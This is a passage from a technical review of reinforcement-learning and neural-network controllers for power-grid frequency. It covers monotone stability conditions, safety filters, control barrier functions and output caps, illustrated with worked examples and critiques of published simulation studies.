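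The researchers also confined AI-enabled players to actions close to their current one, leaving their other advantages in place. The runs then settled at about −970,000, which avoids the collapse but is far below the roughly −15,000 that the game reached with a few unrestricted players. Tapia and colleagues suspect that an intermediate limit would do better, but they did not test one.

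## Simulation experiments: frequency controllers that train well and then oscillate

A controller can train well and still make the grid oscillate, even though large swings in frequency lower its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) trained two neural-network controllers for the same task on a simulated grid. Both succeeded by the usual measure of training, but one then drove the grid into large oscillations. The researchers also proved that a simple condition on a controller's response prevents such oscillations, at least in their model of the grid, and later researchers have built the same condition into their own controllers.

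### Two controllers on the New England network

The experiment used the IEEE 39-bus New England system, a standard test network with ten generators. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. For training, the researchers mathematically reduced the network to the ten generator buses. An inverter-connected resource at a bus, such as a battery, measures the frequency there and adjusts its power in response. The controllers do not communicate with each other.

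Frequency at each bus i follows the swing equation, the standard model of how generators speed up and slow down:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

Mᵢ × dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢ × ωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ × sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here ωᵢ is the frequency deviation at the bus and Mᵢ its inertia. The first term on the right, pᵢ, is the surplus of generation over demand at that bus. The second is the response of conventional generators and of demand that varies with frequency. The third, uᵢ, is the learned controller's response, counted as power taken out of the grid, so it should be positive when frequency is too high and negative when it is too low. The last term is the power flowing out to neighbouring buses. It depends on the strength of each line, Bᵢⱼ, and on the phase angles θ, which measure how far one bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of another's. If one group of generators runs ahead, the lines pull it back like springs,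 and it can overshoot.

Training adjusted the networks to minimise a cost, summed over all the buses:

cost = Σᵢ (largest |ωᵢ| during the run + γ × average of uᵢ²)

The weight γ, set at 0.01, corresponds to c in the first section's example reward. Each run lasted two seconds (200 steps of 0.01 seconds) and started from a random state, with angles within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) and frequencies within 0.1 Hz of their normal values. The 600 rounds of 800 runs each totaled 480,000 runs, or about 11 days of simulated operation.

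The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but the method is more directed than ordinary trial and error. Because the program contains the swing equation, it can work backwards through all 200 steps to calculate how a small change in each network weight would have changed the cost. Training took 18 minutes this way, compared with 70 minutes for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Cui and colleagues trained two neural-network controllers, one unconstrained and one with a stability condition built into its structure. The training loss fell and then levelled off for both, sooner and at a lower value for the constrained network. They then ran both controllers in a more detailed simulation, with fuller models of the generators, their governors and the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency. The constrained controller returned the grid to a steady state, while the unconstrained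 one produced very large oscillations in frequency and angle.

### Why the training cost missed the oscillations

Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to sampling. Training can check only a finite number of runs, and good results on those do not guarantee good results elsewhere. By their own figures, the runs covered the possible starting states thinly. A starting state has twenty variables, an angle and a frequency for each of ten buses. Splitting each variable's range into a high half and a low half gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about 1.05 million, more than twice the number of runs.

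Short training runs can hide a slow-growing fault even when the starting point is perfectly chosen. Suppose a run lasts two seconds, and an oscillation begins at 0.01 Hz and grows by 20% a second. By the end of the run it has reached only 0.014 Hz. If the frequency was 0.1 Hz off at the start, that first deviation remains the largest, so the growing oscillation adds nothing to the main part of the training objective. The oscillation would reach 0.38 Hz after 20 seconds and 2.4 Hz after 30.

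Many "safe" variants of reinforcement learning add penalties, but these leave the same gap because they apply only to what happens in training runs. The paper therefore argues that stability should be a hard requirement.

The distribution shift from switching to a more detailed simulator may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of sampling. Either way, the training loss did not reveal the oscillation.

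### A response that never falls as frequency rises

Cui and colleagues prove that if uᵢ increases with the frequency deviation at every bus, the grid has a single resting point and returns to it. Ordinary droop control meets this stability condition because its response is a straight line with a positive slope. A learned response can be curved, as long as it never slopes downwards.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, V, which is roughly the energy in the disturbance:

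V = ½ × Σᵢ Mᵢ × (ωᵢ − ω*)² + energy stored in the lines + a small extra term

where ω* is the deviation at which the whole grid will settle. Without the extra term, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −Σᵢ Dᵢ × (ωᵢ − ω*)² − Σᵢ (uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*)) × (ωᵢ − ω*)

The first sum always removes energy. In the second, if the response increases with frequency, the two brackets have the same sign, so their product is never negative and the controller can only remove energy. If the response decreases over some range of frequencies, the controller adds energy to any swing within that range. A slight decrease is harmless as long as the first sum removes more energy than the controller adds, so requiring the response to increase with frequency is stricter than necessary.

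The extra term fills a gap in this argument, because both sums are zero whenever every bus is at ω*, even if the angles are still out of place, just as friction removes no energy from a pendulum at the end of its swing. With the extra term, V falls at every moment until the grid is at rest, at least as fast as a decaying exponential.

The result holds from any starting point at which the angles of directly linked buses differ by less than 90 degrees, which covers almost all normal operation. It also doesn't require knowing the inertia or line strengths. Training on an inaccurate model of the network can therefore make the controller less efficient but, in theory, not unstable. This is a considerable advantage over a controller whose stability depends on the conditions it was trained on.

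The researchers built the shape into a neural network using rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. The units switch on one after another as the deviation grows, so the response is made of straight segments. The slope of each segment is the sum of the weights of the units that are on. Suppose three units switch on at 0, 0.05 and 0.1 Hz, with weights of 400, −300 and 500 MW per hertz. The slopes are then 400, 100 and 600 MW per hertz, and at 0.15 Hz the response is 20 + 5 + 30 = 55 MW. All three slopes are positive, so the response rises throughout even though one weight is negative.

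Training adjusts the slopes, which the program keeps at zero or above, and the program computes the weights from them, so training can never produce a downward-sloping piece. A mirror-image set of units handles frequencies below nominal. The first unit on each side switches on at exactly zero deviation, so the controller does nothing when the grid is in balance. A designer who wants a deadband can set the first slope to zero. The controller also keeps its output within the inverter's power limits.

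In tests from random starting states, some further from balance than in training, the constrained controller's average cost was about 11% lower than that of droop control with optimised slopes. When Cui and colleagues applied a sudden rise in load at one bus, frequency fell about as far under either controller, but the constrained controller used much less power to limit the fall.

Unconstrained networks failed again in later experiments by the same group. *Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems*, a doctoral dissertation (Cui, 2024), describes controllers that also return frequency to nominal. After a step in load, an unconstrained network caused large deviations and oscillations, while the structured one settled.

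### What the proof leaves out

The proof uses a simplified swing equation that assumes lossless lines, keeps every voltage at its nominal value and ignores reactive power. These assumptions are common for high-voltage transmission, where losses are small, but they fit local distribution networks badly. According to Cui, the usual methods of stability analysis do not readily apply to lossy lines, and the stability of such networks after a disturbance remains an open problem even in simplified models. Her approach sets a minimum damping (Dᵢ in the swing equation) at each bus. In simulation, a network that met the minimum was stable, while one with less damping drifted away from its set-points.

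The proof also assumes that demand stays constant after the initial disturbance. Cui, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Frequency Control* that almost all advanced frequency controllers rely on this assumption, and that wind and solar power undermine it. If the fluctuations are bounded, an exponentially stable grid will still keep its deviations bounded, but the guaranteed bound tends to be very loose. The researchers therefore add to the controller a weighted sum of quantities that help predict net demand, such as weather, time of day and recent load. The controller continuously adjusts the weights according to the frequency error. They prove that frequency returns to its nominal value if some fixed set of weights describes the real changes in demand and the grid starts close enough to balance.

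That condition is plausible for the daily rise and fall of solar output. It would be much harder to meet for sudden swings in an AI data centre's power demand, unless the data centre shared its schedule with the controller.

The proof's most important assumption for over-reaction is that the controller measures frequency continuously and responds instantly, which no real device does. The detailed simulations included the inverters' frequency-measuring circuits, and the constrained controller still worked with them, but the theorem does not cover delay.

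### How steep the response can be

The theorem sets no upper limit on slope, because in continuous time a steeper response only drains energy faster. Its conditions would hold even for a battery fleet that goes from zero to full power when frequency changes by a thousandth of a hertz, a response close to the on-off rule of the simulated Belgian batteries.

In steps, the result is different. The training simulator uses a stepped version of the swing equation. For a single bus with no lines attached and a response of constant slope s, it reduces to

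ω(k) = (1 − (D + s) × Δt / M) × ω(k−1)

where Δt is the length of a step. This is the simple loop of the previous section, with (D + s) × Δt / M as its gain. It is stable only if that gain stays below 2, so

D + s < 2 × M / Δt

A steep response can therefore meet the theorem's condition and still oscillate. How likely this is depends on the grid. The example grid in the first section has an M of 4,800 MW for each hertz per second and, with every plant taking part, a droop response of 15,000 MW per hertz. The table compares this droop response with the steepest total response the formula allows.

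| Measurement | Steepest stable response (MW per Hz) | Multiple of the grid's droop response |
|---|---|---|
| Every 0.01 s, no delay | 960,000 | 64 |
| Every 0.1 s, no delay | 96,000 | 6.4 |
| Every 0.1 s, one step late | 48,000 | 3.2 |

With the training simulator's 0.01-second steps, a controller would have to be extremely steep to cause trouble on a large grid. Training would probably also expose such a controller, because an oscillation that reverses every hundredth of a second has plenty of time to grow within two seconds. The danger is greater when the real device is slower than the simulated one. If nothing else on the grid responded, a 1,000 MW fleet that switches fully between charging and discharging at nominal frequency, but acts on half-second-old information, would push frequency about 0.1 Hz too far in each direction before reversing.

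The number of controllers matters for the same reason. With instant measurement, the theorem covers any number of them, however steep their combined slope, because each one drains energy. Steps or delay limit how steep that slope can be, which is why the ten batteries in the example can over-correct together without contradicting the theorem.

Later work on frequency control takes partial steps towards limiting slope. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) requires the learned function to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that its slope must have a finite limit, but that limit can be arbitrarily high. *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* (2022) gives a formula for the smallest slope in its network, but over-reaction depends on the largest.

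Cui does give a numerical ceiling for voltage control, where inverters adjust reactive power. For stability, the slopes must lie between 0 and 2X⁻¹, where X is a matrix that describes how strongly reactive power at each bus affects voltages across the network. With one bus, slope times effect must be less than 2, the same limit as in the simple loop. A controller trained without the bounds became unstable in simulation. The simplest safe choice is one low ceiling for every bus, but it excludes many good controllers. Cui instead worked out a separate ceiling for each bus, which lowered the average cost by about 5% compared with the uniform ceiling and about 18% compared with the best linear controller.

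A ceiling of this kind for frequency control would have to depend on inertia and delay. The designer would then need to know something about the grid, so the guarantee would be less independent of the model.

### Returning frequency to nominal

The controllers in the original experiment do the job of droop control. In *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) apply the monotone idea to secondary control and also aim to divide the work among generators at the lowest total cost.

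They start from a conventional controller whose equations solve that cost problem step by step while the grid runs. The only learned part is a function, f, that turns an internal signal, s, into the power command, u = f(s). If f is strictly increasing, has a finite maximum slope and is zero at zero, each command corresponds to exactly one value of s, so adding f changes the path to the solution but not the solution. Yu and colleagues prove that the grid reaches this solution from any starting point. This is a stronger claim than the earlier theorem's, but they prove it for a linear version of the swing equation, in which the power flowing along each line is proportional to the angle difference between its ends, however large that difference is.

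They criticize earlier work for usually assuming a monotone response without explaining its role. This is slightly unfair to Cui and colleagues, who proved that a monotone response is sufficient for stability, though neither paper shows that it is necessary.

The change to the training loss is more important. Yu and colleagues add a term that weights the squared frequency deviation by e^(αt), with α set at 3. A deviation two seconds into a run counts about 400 times as much as the same deviation at the start, so a slowly growing oscillation is penalized heavily. They prove that frequency would converge exponentially if this term stayed finite over an endless run, but acknowledge that real training cannot meet that condition. Their runs had 6,000 steps, compared with 200 in the original experiment.

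The test was again on the 39-bus network, with a sudden disturbance at five buses:

| | Learned controller | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence time (seconds) | 4.38 | 7.07 |
| Largest frequency deviation | 0.1680 | 0.1796 |
| Control cost | 123.3 | 133.8 |

Convergence was 38% faster, while the dip was only about 6% smaller and the cost 8% lower. These figures come from one pattern of disturbance. The baseline was an untrained linear controller, so some of the gain may come from tuning rather than from the curved response.

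The design also needs better measurements, because the controller cannot observe the disturbance directly and has to infer it, partly from how fast frequency is changing. That rate is sensitive to noise, and smoothing out the noise takes time. The proof is in continuous time and assumes no such delay.

### Copying an optimiser in a microgrid

Delay and steepness matter most where inertia is low, as in a microgrid, a small network that can run on its own. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate a 33-node microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. The turbines can briefly supply extra power by slowing their rotors. The aim is to keep frequency above 59.5 Hz after a sudden rise in load.

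Their controller learns by imitation. For each of many sample disturbances, an optimiser takes the size of the disturbance and calculates the least turbine support that will keep frequency within the limit. Nobody has that information in a real emergency, so a neural network learns to reproduce the optimiser's commands from local measurements alone, namely frequency, two readings from the diesel generator's governor and the turbine's rotor speed.

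To ensure stability, the researchers look for a Lyapunov function that falls from each time step to the next. Training alternates between matching the optimiser and satisfying this condition. Because the condition applies to a discrete-time system, it excludes responses that are too steep for the chosen step length, which the monotone theorem does not. However, the certificate holds only for a particular linear model with four variables, which is simpler than the full microgrid.

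A plain linear controller also trained well and then became unstable. Kamal and colleagues first fitted a linear rule to the optimiser's commands for one disturbance. The rule kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but frequency then began to diverge until they added a stability constraint to the fitting, which made it settle. A controller of any kind, not just a neural network, can therefore imitate good behaviour closely over a short period and still be unstable. The researchers used a neural network because the linear rule could not match the optimiser across disturbances of different sizes.

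In a detailed simulation of the microgrid, they tested sudden imbalances of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 MW. Without the learned controller, the largest imbalance lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz. With it, the lowest frequency was about 59.5 Hz in all three cases.

Training taught the network to stop the fall in frequency almost exactly at the limit, because any further support would count as wasted effort. This leaves no room for error, and in the simpler model, small errors in the network's commands took some runs slightly below 59.5 Hz. Kamal and colleagues reply that load-shedding relays wait before they act, so a brief dip would not normally trigger them, and that a designer could train for a stricter limit. The stricter limit seems better because it does not depend on how somebody else has set the relays.

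The network also fails to output exactly zero when the frequency deviation is zero. The researchers added a deadband that cancels small commands, but in the tests it caused a visible jump in turbine power at 15.5 seconds. The ReLU design of the original experiment avoids the problem because it is built to output zero at zero deviation.

A second learned controller at another bus, with no communication between the two, also kept frequency within the limit. Kamal and colleagues conclude that their method solves the problem of scaling up such control. Two controllers are weak evidence for that, especially as the certificate covers each controller only with its own generator and turbine. The small inertia is another reason for caution. By the formula above, the two diesel generators have an M of only about 0.13 MW for each hertz per second. If measurements are taken every 0.1 seconds and arrive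 one step late, the steepest stable response is about 1.3 MW per hertz. A single 1 MW turbine that reached full output at a deviation of 0.5 Hz would respond at 2 MW per hertz, which is too steep. This rough calculation ignores the governors and the turbines' own dynamics, but it shows that an ordinary response can be too steep for a small grid.

Equipment can be unstable even when grid frequency is stable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* that the fast control loops inside a battery's converter can interact with the grid and become unstable while the battery is supporting frequency. To prevent this, they use a filter that corrects the learned controller's command before the converter carries it out.

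## Simulation experiments: filters that check each action

A safety filter sits between a learned controller and the equipment. At each step it works out which actions are safe and changes or blocks any command outside that set. Monotone networks, by contrast, make a controller safe by restricting the shape of its response before training. Researchers have tested safety filters on frequency control, automatic generation control (AGC) and battery converters, almost entirely in simulation. Most enforce limits on frequency, voltage or angle. A correction can be far too large without breaking any of those limits, so these filters give only partial protection against over-reaction.

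### Safe in training, unsafe in testing

The usual alternative to a filter is a penalty in the reward, equal to a weight times the amount by which the controller breaks a limit. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, trained a frequency controller this way on a modified 9-bus test network with three generators, three controllable inverter-based plants and three fluctuating loads. Generator angles had to stay within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their normal values. The controller broke that limit early in training and stopped doing so with more training, but it broke limits again in testing.

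Like Cui and colleagues, Tabas and Zhang attribute this partly to the limited number of disturbances that training can include. The weight is also difficult to choose, because a low λ does little to keep the controller within the limit and a high one can stop training from converging. Their training runs covered only about 17 minutes of simulated operation, but more training may not solve the problem, since the unconstrained network of Cui and colleagues trained for far longer and still made the grid oscillate.

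Some designers use a penalty that grows without bound as the grid approaches a limit. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) describes a load-shedding controller with such a term in its reward. The term guides training, but nothing checks the controller's actions after training. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, such terms also have to be formulated and tuned accurately, which takes knowledge of the system.

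### States from which the grid can stay safe

A filter must check whether the grid can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. Suppose the example grid from the first section is at 49.9 Hz, with a lower limit of 49.5 Hz and a shortage of 1,000 MW. If its plants can add 200 MW a second, they need 5 seconds to close the gap. Frequency falls by about 0.52 Hz in that time, to 49.38 Hz, so no controller can keep the grid within its limits even though it starts well within them. With a shortage of 500 MW, frequency would fall by only 0.13 Hz and stay above the limit.

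Tabas and Zhang therefore compute a robust controlled-invariant set, S. From any state in S, some control rule can keep the grid in S forever, whatever disturbances arrive, as long as they stay within assumed bounds. If S lies entirely within the operating limits, a grid that stays in S never breaks them. For a state x, the safe actions are then

Ω(x) = all available actions u that put the next state in S under every allowed disturbance

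A controller that always picks from Ω(x) stays safe, because each safe action leads to another state in S, which also has at least one safe action.

Finding the largest S is hard in general. Tabas and Zhang restrict the search to sets with flat faces and to a linear control rule, Kx, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed number. An existing algorithm then finds an approximately largest set and a rule that keeps the grid inside it. The linear rule is safe but not especially efficient, so the neural network is used to improve on it without leaving Ω(x).

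The network does this by choosing a position within the safe range. It outputs a number v between −1 and 1, and every value of v corresponds to a safe command. For example, suppose one battery can safely deliver between 200 and 1,400 MW at some moment, and the linear rule gives 600 MW. At v = 0 the battery delivers the linear rule's 600 MW, at v = 1 it delivers 1,400 MW, and at v = −1 it delivers 200 MW. The power changes linearly on each side of v = 0, so v = 0.5 gives 1,000 MW and v = −0.5 gives 400 MW.

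With several batteries, v is a list of numbers and the safe actions form a many-sided region. The command is then

u = Kx + (largest |vᵢ| / γ(v)) × v

where γ(v) is the factor by which the region, measured from the linear rule's command, would have to expand or shrink for v to lie exactly on its edge. Computing γ(v) only requires taking the largest of a list of ratios. The more common method is projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, and it usually requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. The formula is faster, and because it is differentiable, training can take the filter into account.

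The filtered controller stayed within the limits in tests with the same starting states and disturbances under which the penalty-trained controller had failed. It also had a lower total cost than the linear rule alone. In principle, an optimally trained network can do no worse than that rule, since it can reproduce the rule by always outputting zero, but actual training may not find the optimum.

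The guarantee depends on a linear model of the grid, and the tests also used one. Designers can treat the difference between the model and a real grid as an extra disturbance, but larger disturbances shrink the safe set S, and if they are large enough, no safe set exists. The controller must also know the angle and frequency of every generator, so it needs a central computer and fast communication. Tabas and Zhang leave a decentralised version and changes in how the network is connected to later work.

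### Margins that may only shrink slowly

A control barrier function is a simpler way to decide which actions are safe. The designer defines a margin, h, that is positive inside the limit and zero at it, and requires that

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is wide, but it has to shrink more and more slowly as it narrows. At the fastest permitted rate it decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

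Take the example grid again, where an imbalance of 4,800 MW changes frequency by 1 Hz per second if damping is ignored. It is short of 1,000 MW and frequency has fallen to 49.7 Hz. The limits are 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, and α is 0.5 per second. If batteries supply u megawatts, then

df/dt = (u − 1,000) / 4,800

The margin to the lower limit is 0.2 Hz, so frequency may fall by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 Hz per second. u must therefore be at least 1,000 − 480 = 520 MW. The margin to the upper limit is 0.8 Hz, so frequency may rise by at most 0.4 Hz per second, and u can be at most 1,000 + 1,920 = 2,920 MW. The filter accepts any response from 520 to 2,920 MW.

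A response of 2,500 MW therefore passes, although it is two and a half times what the grid needs. If the controller keeps requesting 2,500 MW, the filter first intervenes after about 0.6 seconds, at 49.875 Hz, and then cuts the response just enough to slow the rise in frequency. This keeps frequency below 50.5 Hz, as intended, but it still passes 50 Hz after one second and 50.3 Hz in under three seconds, and every other controller on the grid then has to correct in the opposite direction.

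A smaller α would catch this over-reaction:

| α (per second) | Lowest permitted response at 49.7 Hz (MW) | Highest permitted response (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 904 | 1,384 |
| 0.5 | 520 | 2,920 |
| 2 | −920 | 8,680 |

In the last row, the batteries could even charge at 920 MW during a shortage. With an α of 0.1, the filter allows only responses close to the true shortage, but it then largely determines the response itself and needs an accurate estimate of the shortage.

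The rule also assumes continuous checking. If the batteries hold a command for T seconds, they can use up a fraction α × T of the margin before the next check. Holding 2,920 MW for 2 seconds would take frequency exactly to 50.5 Hz, and holding it for 4 seconds would take it to 51.3 Hz. The designer therefore has to keep α below 1/T, just as delay limits a controller's gain.

### A filter for automatic generation control

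AGC is an attractive task for learning because the conventional method ignores some factors. It does not consider the limits on power flows through the network, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *Coordinated Active Power-Frequency Control Based on Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Some of that team work for State Grid's East China branch. Staff of State Grid's Beijing company and an academic colleague wrote a similar study, *Safe dynamic optimization of automatic generation control via imitation-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). According to that study, ordinary reinforcement learning frequently breaks frequency limits while it trains.

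*Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Automatic Generation Control* (Mohamed, Nguyen and Kundur, 2025) uses a barrier function to filter a learned controller's instructions. The simulated grid has two areas joined by a line, each with one thermal and one hydro generator. The controller reads the frequency of both areas and the flow on the connecting line, and sends new instructions every 2 seconds. Before the generators receive an instruction, the filter predicts the frequency half a second ahead and compares it with a limit of 0.4 Hz above or below nominal. It uses a logarithmic version of the barrier rule, which reduces the frequency's permitted rate of approach to zero at the limit.

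In training, each flag from the filter ended the run and gave the controller a 200-point penalty, compared with 100,000 points for an actual violation. The filter raised flags in a few early runs, and the controller never received the larger penalty. This is good evidence that the filter detected dangerous instructions in time, but weaker evidence that the grid would have stayed safe afterwards, because each flagged run stopped at that point.

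In a separate test that partly fills this gap, Mohamed and colleagues sent one generator an erroneous instruction that would have pushed frequency more than 0.5 Hz too high in both areas. The filter reduced the instruction, and frequency stayed within the limit even when load changed by 2% at 40 seconds. The instruction called for too much generation, so the test concerns over-reaction, but the researchers wrote the instruction themselves rather than taking it from a learned controller.

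Mohamed and colleagues compared the learned controller with a conventional proportional-integral controller, which responds to the current error and its accumulated total. After a 5% change in load, the learned controller made smaller changes to generators' instructions and kept the flow between the areas closer to schedule. They claim an advantage only in some respects and present the comparison in graphs. They did not test the learned controller without the filter, so the filter's effect on performance is unknown. The grid model was linear, and they call the work a foundation for later verification and application studies.

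### The claim of 100% stability in battery converters

Liu and colleagues do measure what their filter costs. They simulated a battery supporting frequency through 50 successive load disturbances and compared three cases:

| | Largest frequency deviation (Hz) |
|---|---|
| No battery | 0.7338 |
| Learned controller, no filter | 0.4017 |
| Learned controller with filter | 0.4371 |

The filter was meant to keep the battery's converter stable, but it reduced the improvement from the battery by about a tenth. Liu and colleagues claim "100%" stability without violations.

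The filter uses two neural networks. The first predicts the converter's impedance, which describes how its current responds to small voltage ripples, at any combination of voltage and current. The researchers used this prediction and the grid's impedance in a standard stability test to label each operating point as stable or unstable. The second network learned to reproduce those labels. When the controller proposes a point that the second network classifies as unstable, the filter searches for the nearest point classified as stable. It tries a limited number of directions at each distance, so it may choose a point further away than necessary.

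The 100% figure means that the filter's own classifier classified every command it let through as stable. That classifier was 99.64% accurate on validation data, an error rate of 0.36%. At one decision a second, the same rate would produce about 310 wrong classifications a day. Some of those would be harmless, since rejecting a stable point only reduces performance. But classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between classes, and the filter moves commands to just inside that boundary. The error rate for corrected commands could therefore be well above 0.36%. A stricter confidence threshold would provide some protection but would further reduce frequency support.

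The labels also have limits. The training data included only five values of the current that carries reactive power, spaced 10 amperes apart, so the network has to estimate where the boundary runs between them. The stability test covers small ripples around a fixed operating point, but not large, sudden moves between points. It also assumes a particular grid impedance, but the actual impedance changes when operators switch a line.

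A laboratory experiment gives the claim some support. Liu and colleagues connected a small physical converter to a device that imitates the grid, and tested four pairs of operating points, each with an unfiltered point and its corrected version. The currents oscillated and became distorted at the unfiltered points but were nearly regular at the corrected ones. In one pair, the filter reduced the current that carries real power by 27%, from 18.0 to 13.1 amperes. The four successful corrections show that the method can work on hardware, but they cannot establish a 100% success rate.

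### A filter on more detailed grid models

Most barrier filters for power grids use simplified models that leave out the voltages across the network. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) presents a filter whose model includes them. The filter makes the smallest possible changes to the reference signals that generators' voltage and speed controls receive. The design accepts a learned controller in place of these conventional controls, but the published tests do not include one.

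The tests used a two-area, four-generator network and the 39-bus New England network. Frequency had to stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal, and voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its rated value. Albustami and colleagues report the worst margins in squared units. The table converts them, assuming that the nominal frequency was 60 Hz and that rising load pushed voltage down.

| Test | Conventional controls alone | With the filter |
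|---|---|---|
| Two-area, load up 5%, voltage limits only | Lowest voltage 0.957 | Lowest voltage 0.972 |
| Two-area, load up 5%, voltage and frequency limits | Voltage limit broken | Within limits |
| Two-area, generator lost | 0.66 Hz deviation | 0.62 Hz deviation |
| 39-bus, generator lost | 0.25 Hz deviation | 0.09 Hz deviation |
| 39-bus, load up 15% | Lowest voltage 0.84 | Lowest voltage 0.92 |
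| 39-bus, load up 20% | Voltage collapse after 2.6 seconds | Lowest voltage 0.91, no collapse |

The last two rows show the most impressive results. The filtered grid still broke its limits in both, but only temporarily, while the unfiltered grid collapsed. In the fourth row, the runs with and without the filter should have matched, because the filter made no corrections. They didn't match, so something else must have differed between them, which makes the small gain in the third row hard to trust.

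The filter could also supervise voltage at only seven buses on the 39-bus network. It worked only at generators, since other buses have no local means of raising voltage, and only where voltage started inside the limits. Albustami and colleagues did not estimate what the corrections would cost in fuel or wear. Their formal proofs of safety cover only mild disturbances, with load rising by 2%.

### What defeats a filter

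A filter calculates safe actions from a model, so errors in the model carry over to those actions. In the barrier example, if the true shortage were 1,500 MW but the filter estimated it at 1,000 MW, a controller that supplied only the minimum the filter required would let frequency settle at about 49.29 Hz, 0.21 Hz below the limit. Albustami and colleagues prove more generally that if the model error is bounded, the violation is bounded too. In the simple case, the violation is at most the error in the rate of change of frequency divided by α. A smaller α therefore restricts over-reaction more but makes the filter more sensitive to a wrong estimate of the shortage. At an α of 0.1, which blocked the 2,500 MW over-reaction, the same mistake could let frequency fall 1.04 Hz below the limit.

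Such estimates are hard to get right because nothing on the grid measures the total imbalance directly. The filter of Albustami and colleagues needs both the size of the disturbance and its rate of change. When an AI data centre adds 24 MW in 0.3 seconds, there is little time to estimate them.

A wrong inertia constant does less harm if the filter checks continuously, because it then changes only the effective α. When commands are held, the error can be serious. If the real constant is 2 seconds and the filter assumes 4, a permitted response of 2,920 MW raises frequency by 0.8 Hz per second. After 2 seconds the grid frequency is 51.3 Hz instead of 50.5 Hz.

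A false measurement can cause errors in both the filter and the controller if they read the same sensor. If a sensor sticks at 49.6 Hz while the grid is balanced and actually at 50.3 Hz, the filter would accept a surplus of up to 2,160 MW, when the correct ceiling is 480 MW. The filter can also cause an over-reaction by itself. If a faulty signal shows a frequency of 49.52 Hz, falling at a rate that implies a 1,000 MW shortage, the filter forces the batteries to deliver at least 952 MW, even if the controller proposed much less. A second, independent sensor would expose both errors.

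Sometimes no safe action exists. If the grid is at 49.55 Hz and short of 3,000 MW, the barrier rule with α = 0.5 requires at least 2,880 MW. Batteries totaling 2,000 MW cannot supply it, and frequency reaches the limit in about a quarter of a second. Albustami and colleagues let their filter relax the rule at a high penalty, to keep any breach of the limit as small as possible. This happened in several of their tests. The invariant set of Tabas and Zhang avoids the problem by excluding states without a safe action, but a disturbance larger than the assumed maximum can push the grid out of the set.

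The filter takes longest to compute when it is most needed. Albustami and colleagues allowed 20 milliseconds per step, and the average stayed below that in every test. On the 39-bus network, however, single steps took up to 38 milliseconds in the 15% load rise and 87 milliseconds in the 20% rise. Most of that time was spent calculating how each command would affect voltage several stages later, through the generators' own controls. Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses, but the filter could not be applied even to a 140-bus system, because the one-off preparation of the equations did not finish in practical time.

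Copies of a filter can also over-react together, even when each one checks its own site's action correctly. Suppose ten battery sites each run the barrier filter from the example, and each filter is set up as if its site were the only one responding. Each filter then requires at least 520 MW from its site. If the sites all have that capacity, together they deliver at least 5,200 MW against a shortage of 1,000 MW. To prevent this, a central filter has to check the combined response, or each site has to be given its share.

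### Caps, ramp limits and deadbands

Simple bounds need no model of the grid while they operate, and an engineer can verify them by reading the settings. An output cap limits how much power a controller can command, whatever it has learned. On the example grid, where all the plants together provide 15,000 MW of droop response per hertz, a fleet capped at 1,500 MW could shift the settled frequency by at most 0.1 Hz if it injected that full amount by mistake. The cap would also have cut the 2,500 MW response to 1,500 MW. But it limits useful help too, so a fleet with a low cap cannot cover the loss of a large power station.

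A ramp limit restricts how fast the output may change, which gives other controllers time to respond and the next measurement time to arrive. At a limit of 500 MW per second, the battery fleet needs 5 seconds to reach 2,500 MW. But a tight limit acts much like a delay, because it slows both the response to a shortage and the correction after an overshoot. Covering a 1,000 MW shortage takes 2 seconds at that rate, and frequency dips by 0.21 Hz, compared with 0.05 Hz if the batteries respond in half a second. After an overshoot to 2,500 MW, the fleet takes 3 seconds to return to 1,000 MW, and the surplus meanwhile raises frequency by up to 0.47 Hz.

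With a deadband of 0.02 Hz either side of nominal, the batteries would leave steady imbalances of up to about 300 MW to droop control on the example grid. The response should start from zero at the edge of the band. If a controller with a slope of 5,000 MW per hertz switches to its full response at 0.02 Hz, its output jumps by 100 MW whenever frequency crosses the edge, and many such controllers would jump together.

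These bounds make an over-reaction smaller or slower but do not make the loop stable. A capped fleet that acts on old information can still swing between its maximum charge and discharge. A barrier filter checks the grid's limits but not whether a response is proportionate. Using both protects against more than either alone, and a cap still works when the filter's model or sensor is wrong. Both suit commands that a filter can trim, but opening a line or disconnecting a district is all or nothing and needs a different kind of check.

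### Falling back on a conventional controller

A filter can hand control to a conventional controller instead of correcting a learned controller's commands one by one. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that, after deployment, a flag could trigger a return to a controller that engineers have already validated, but they did not test this handover.

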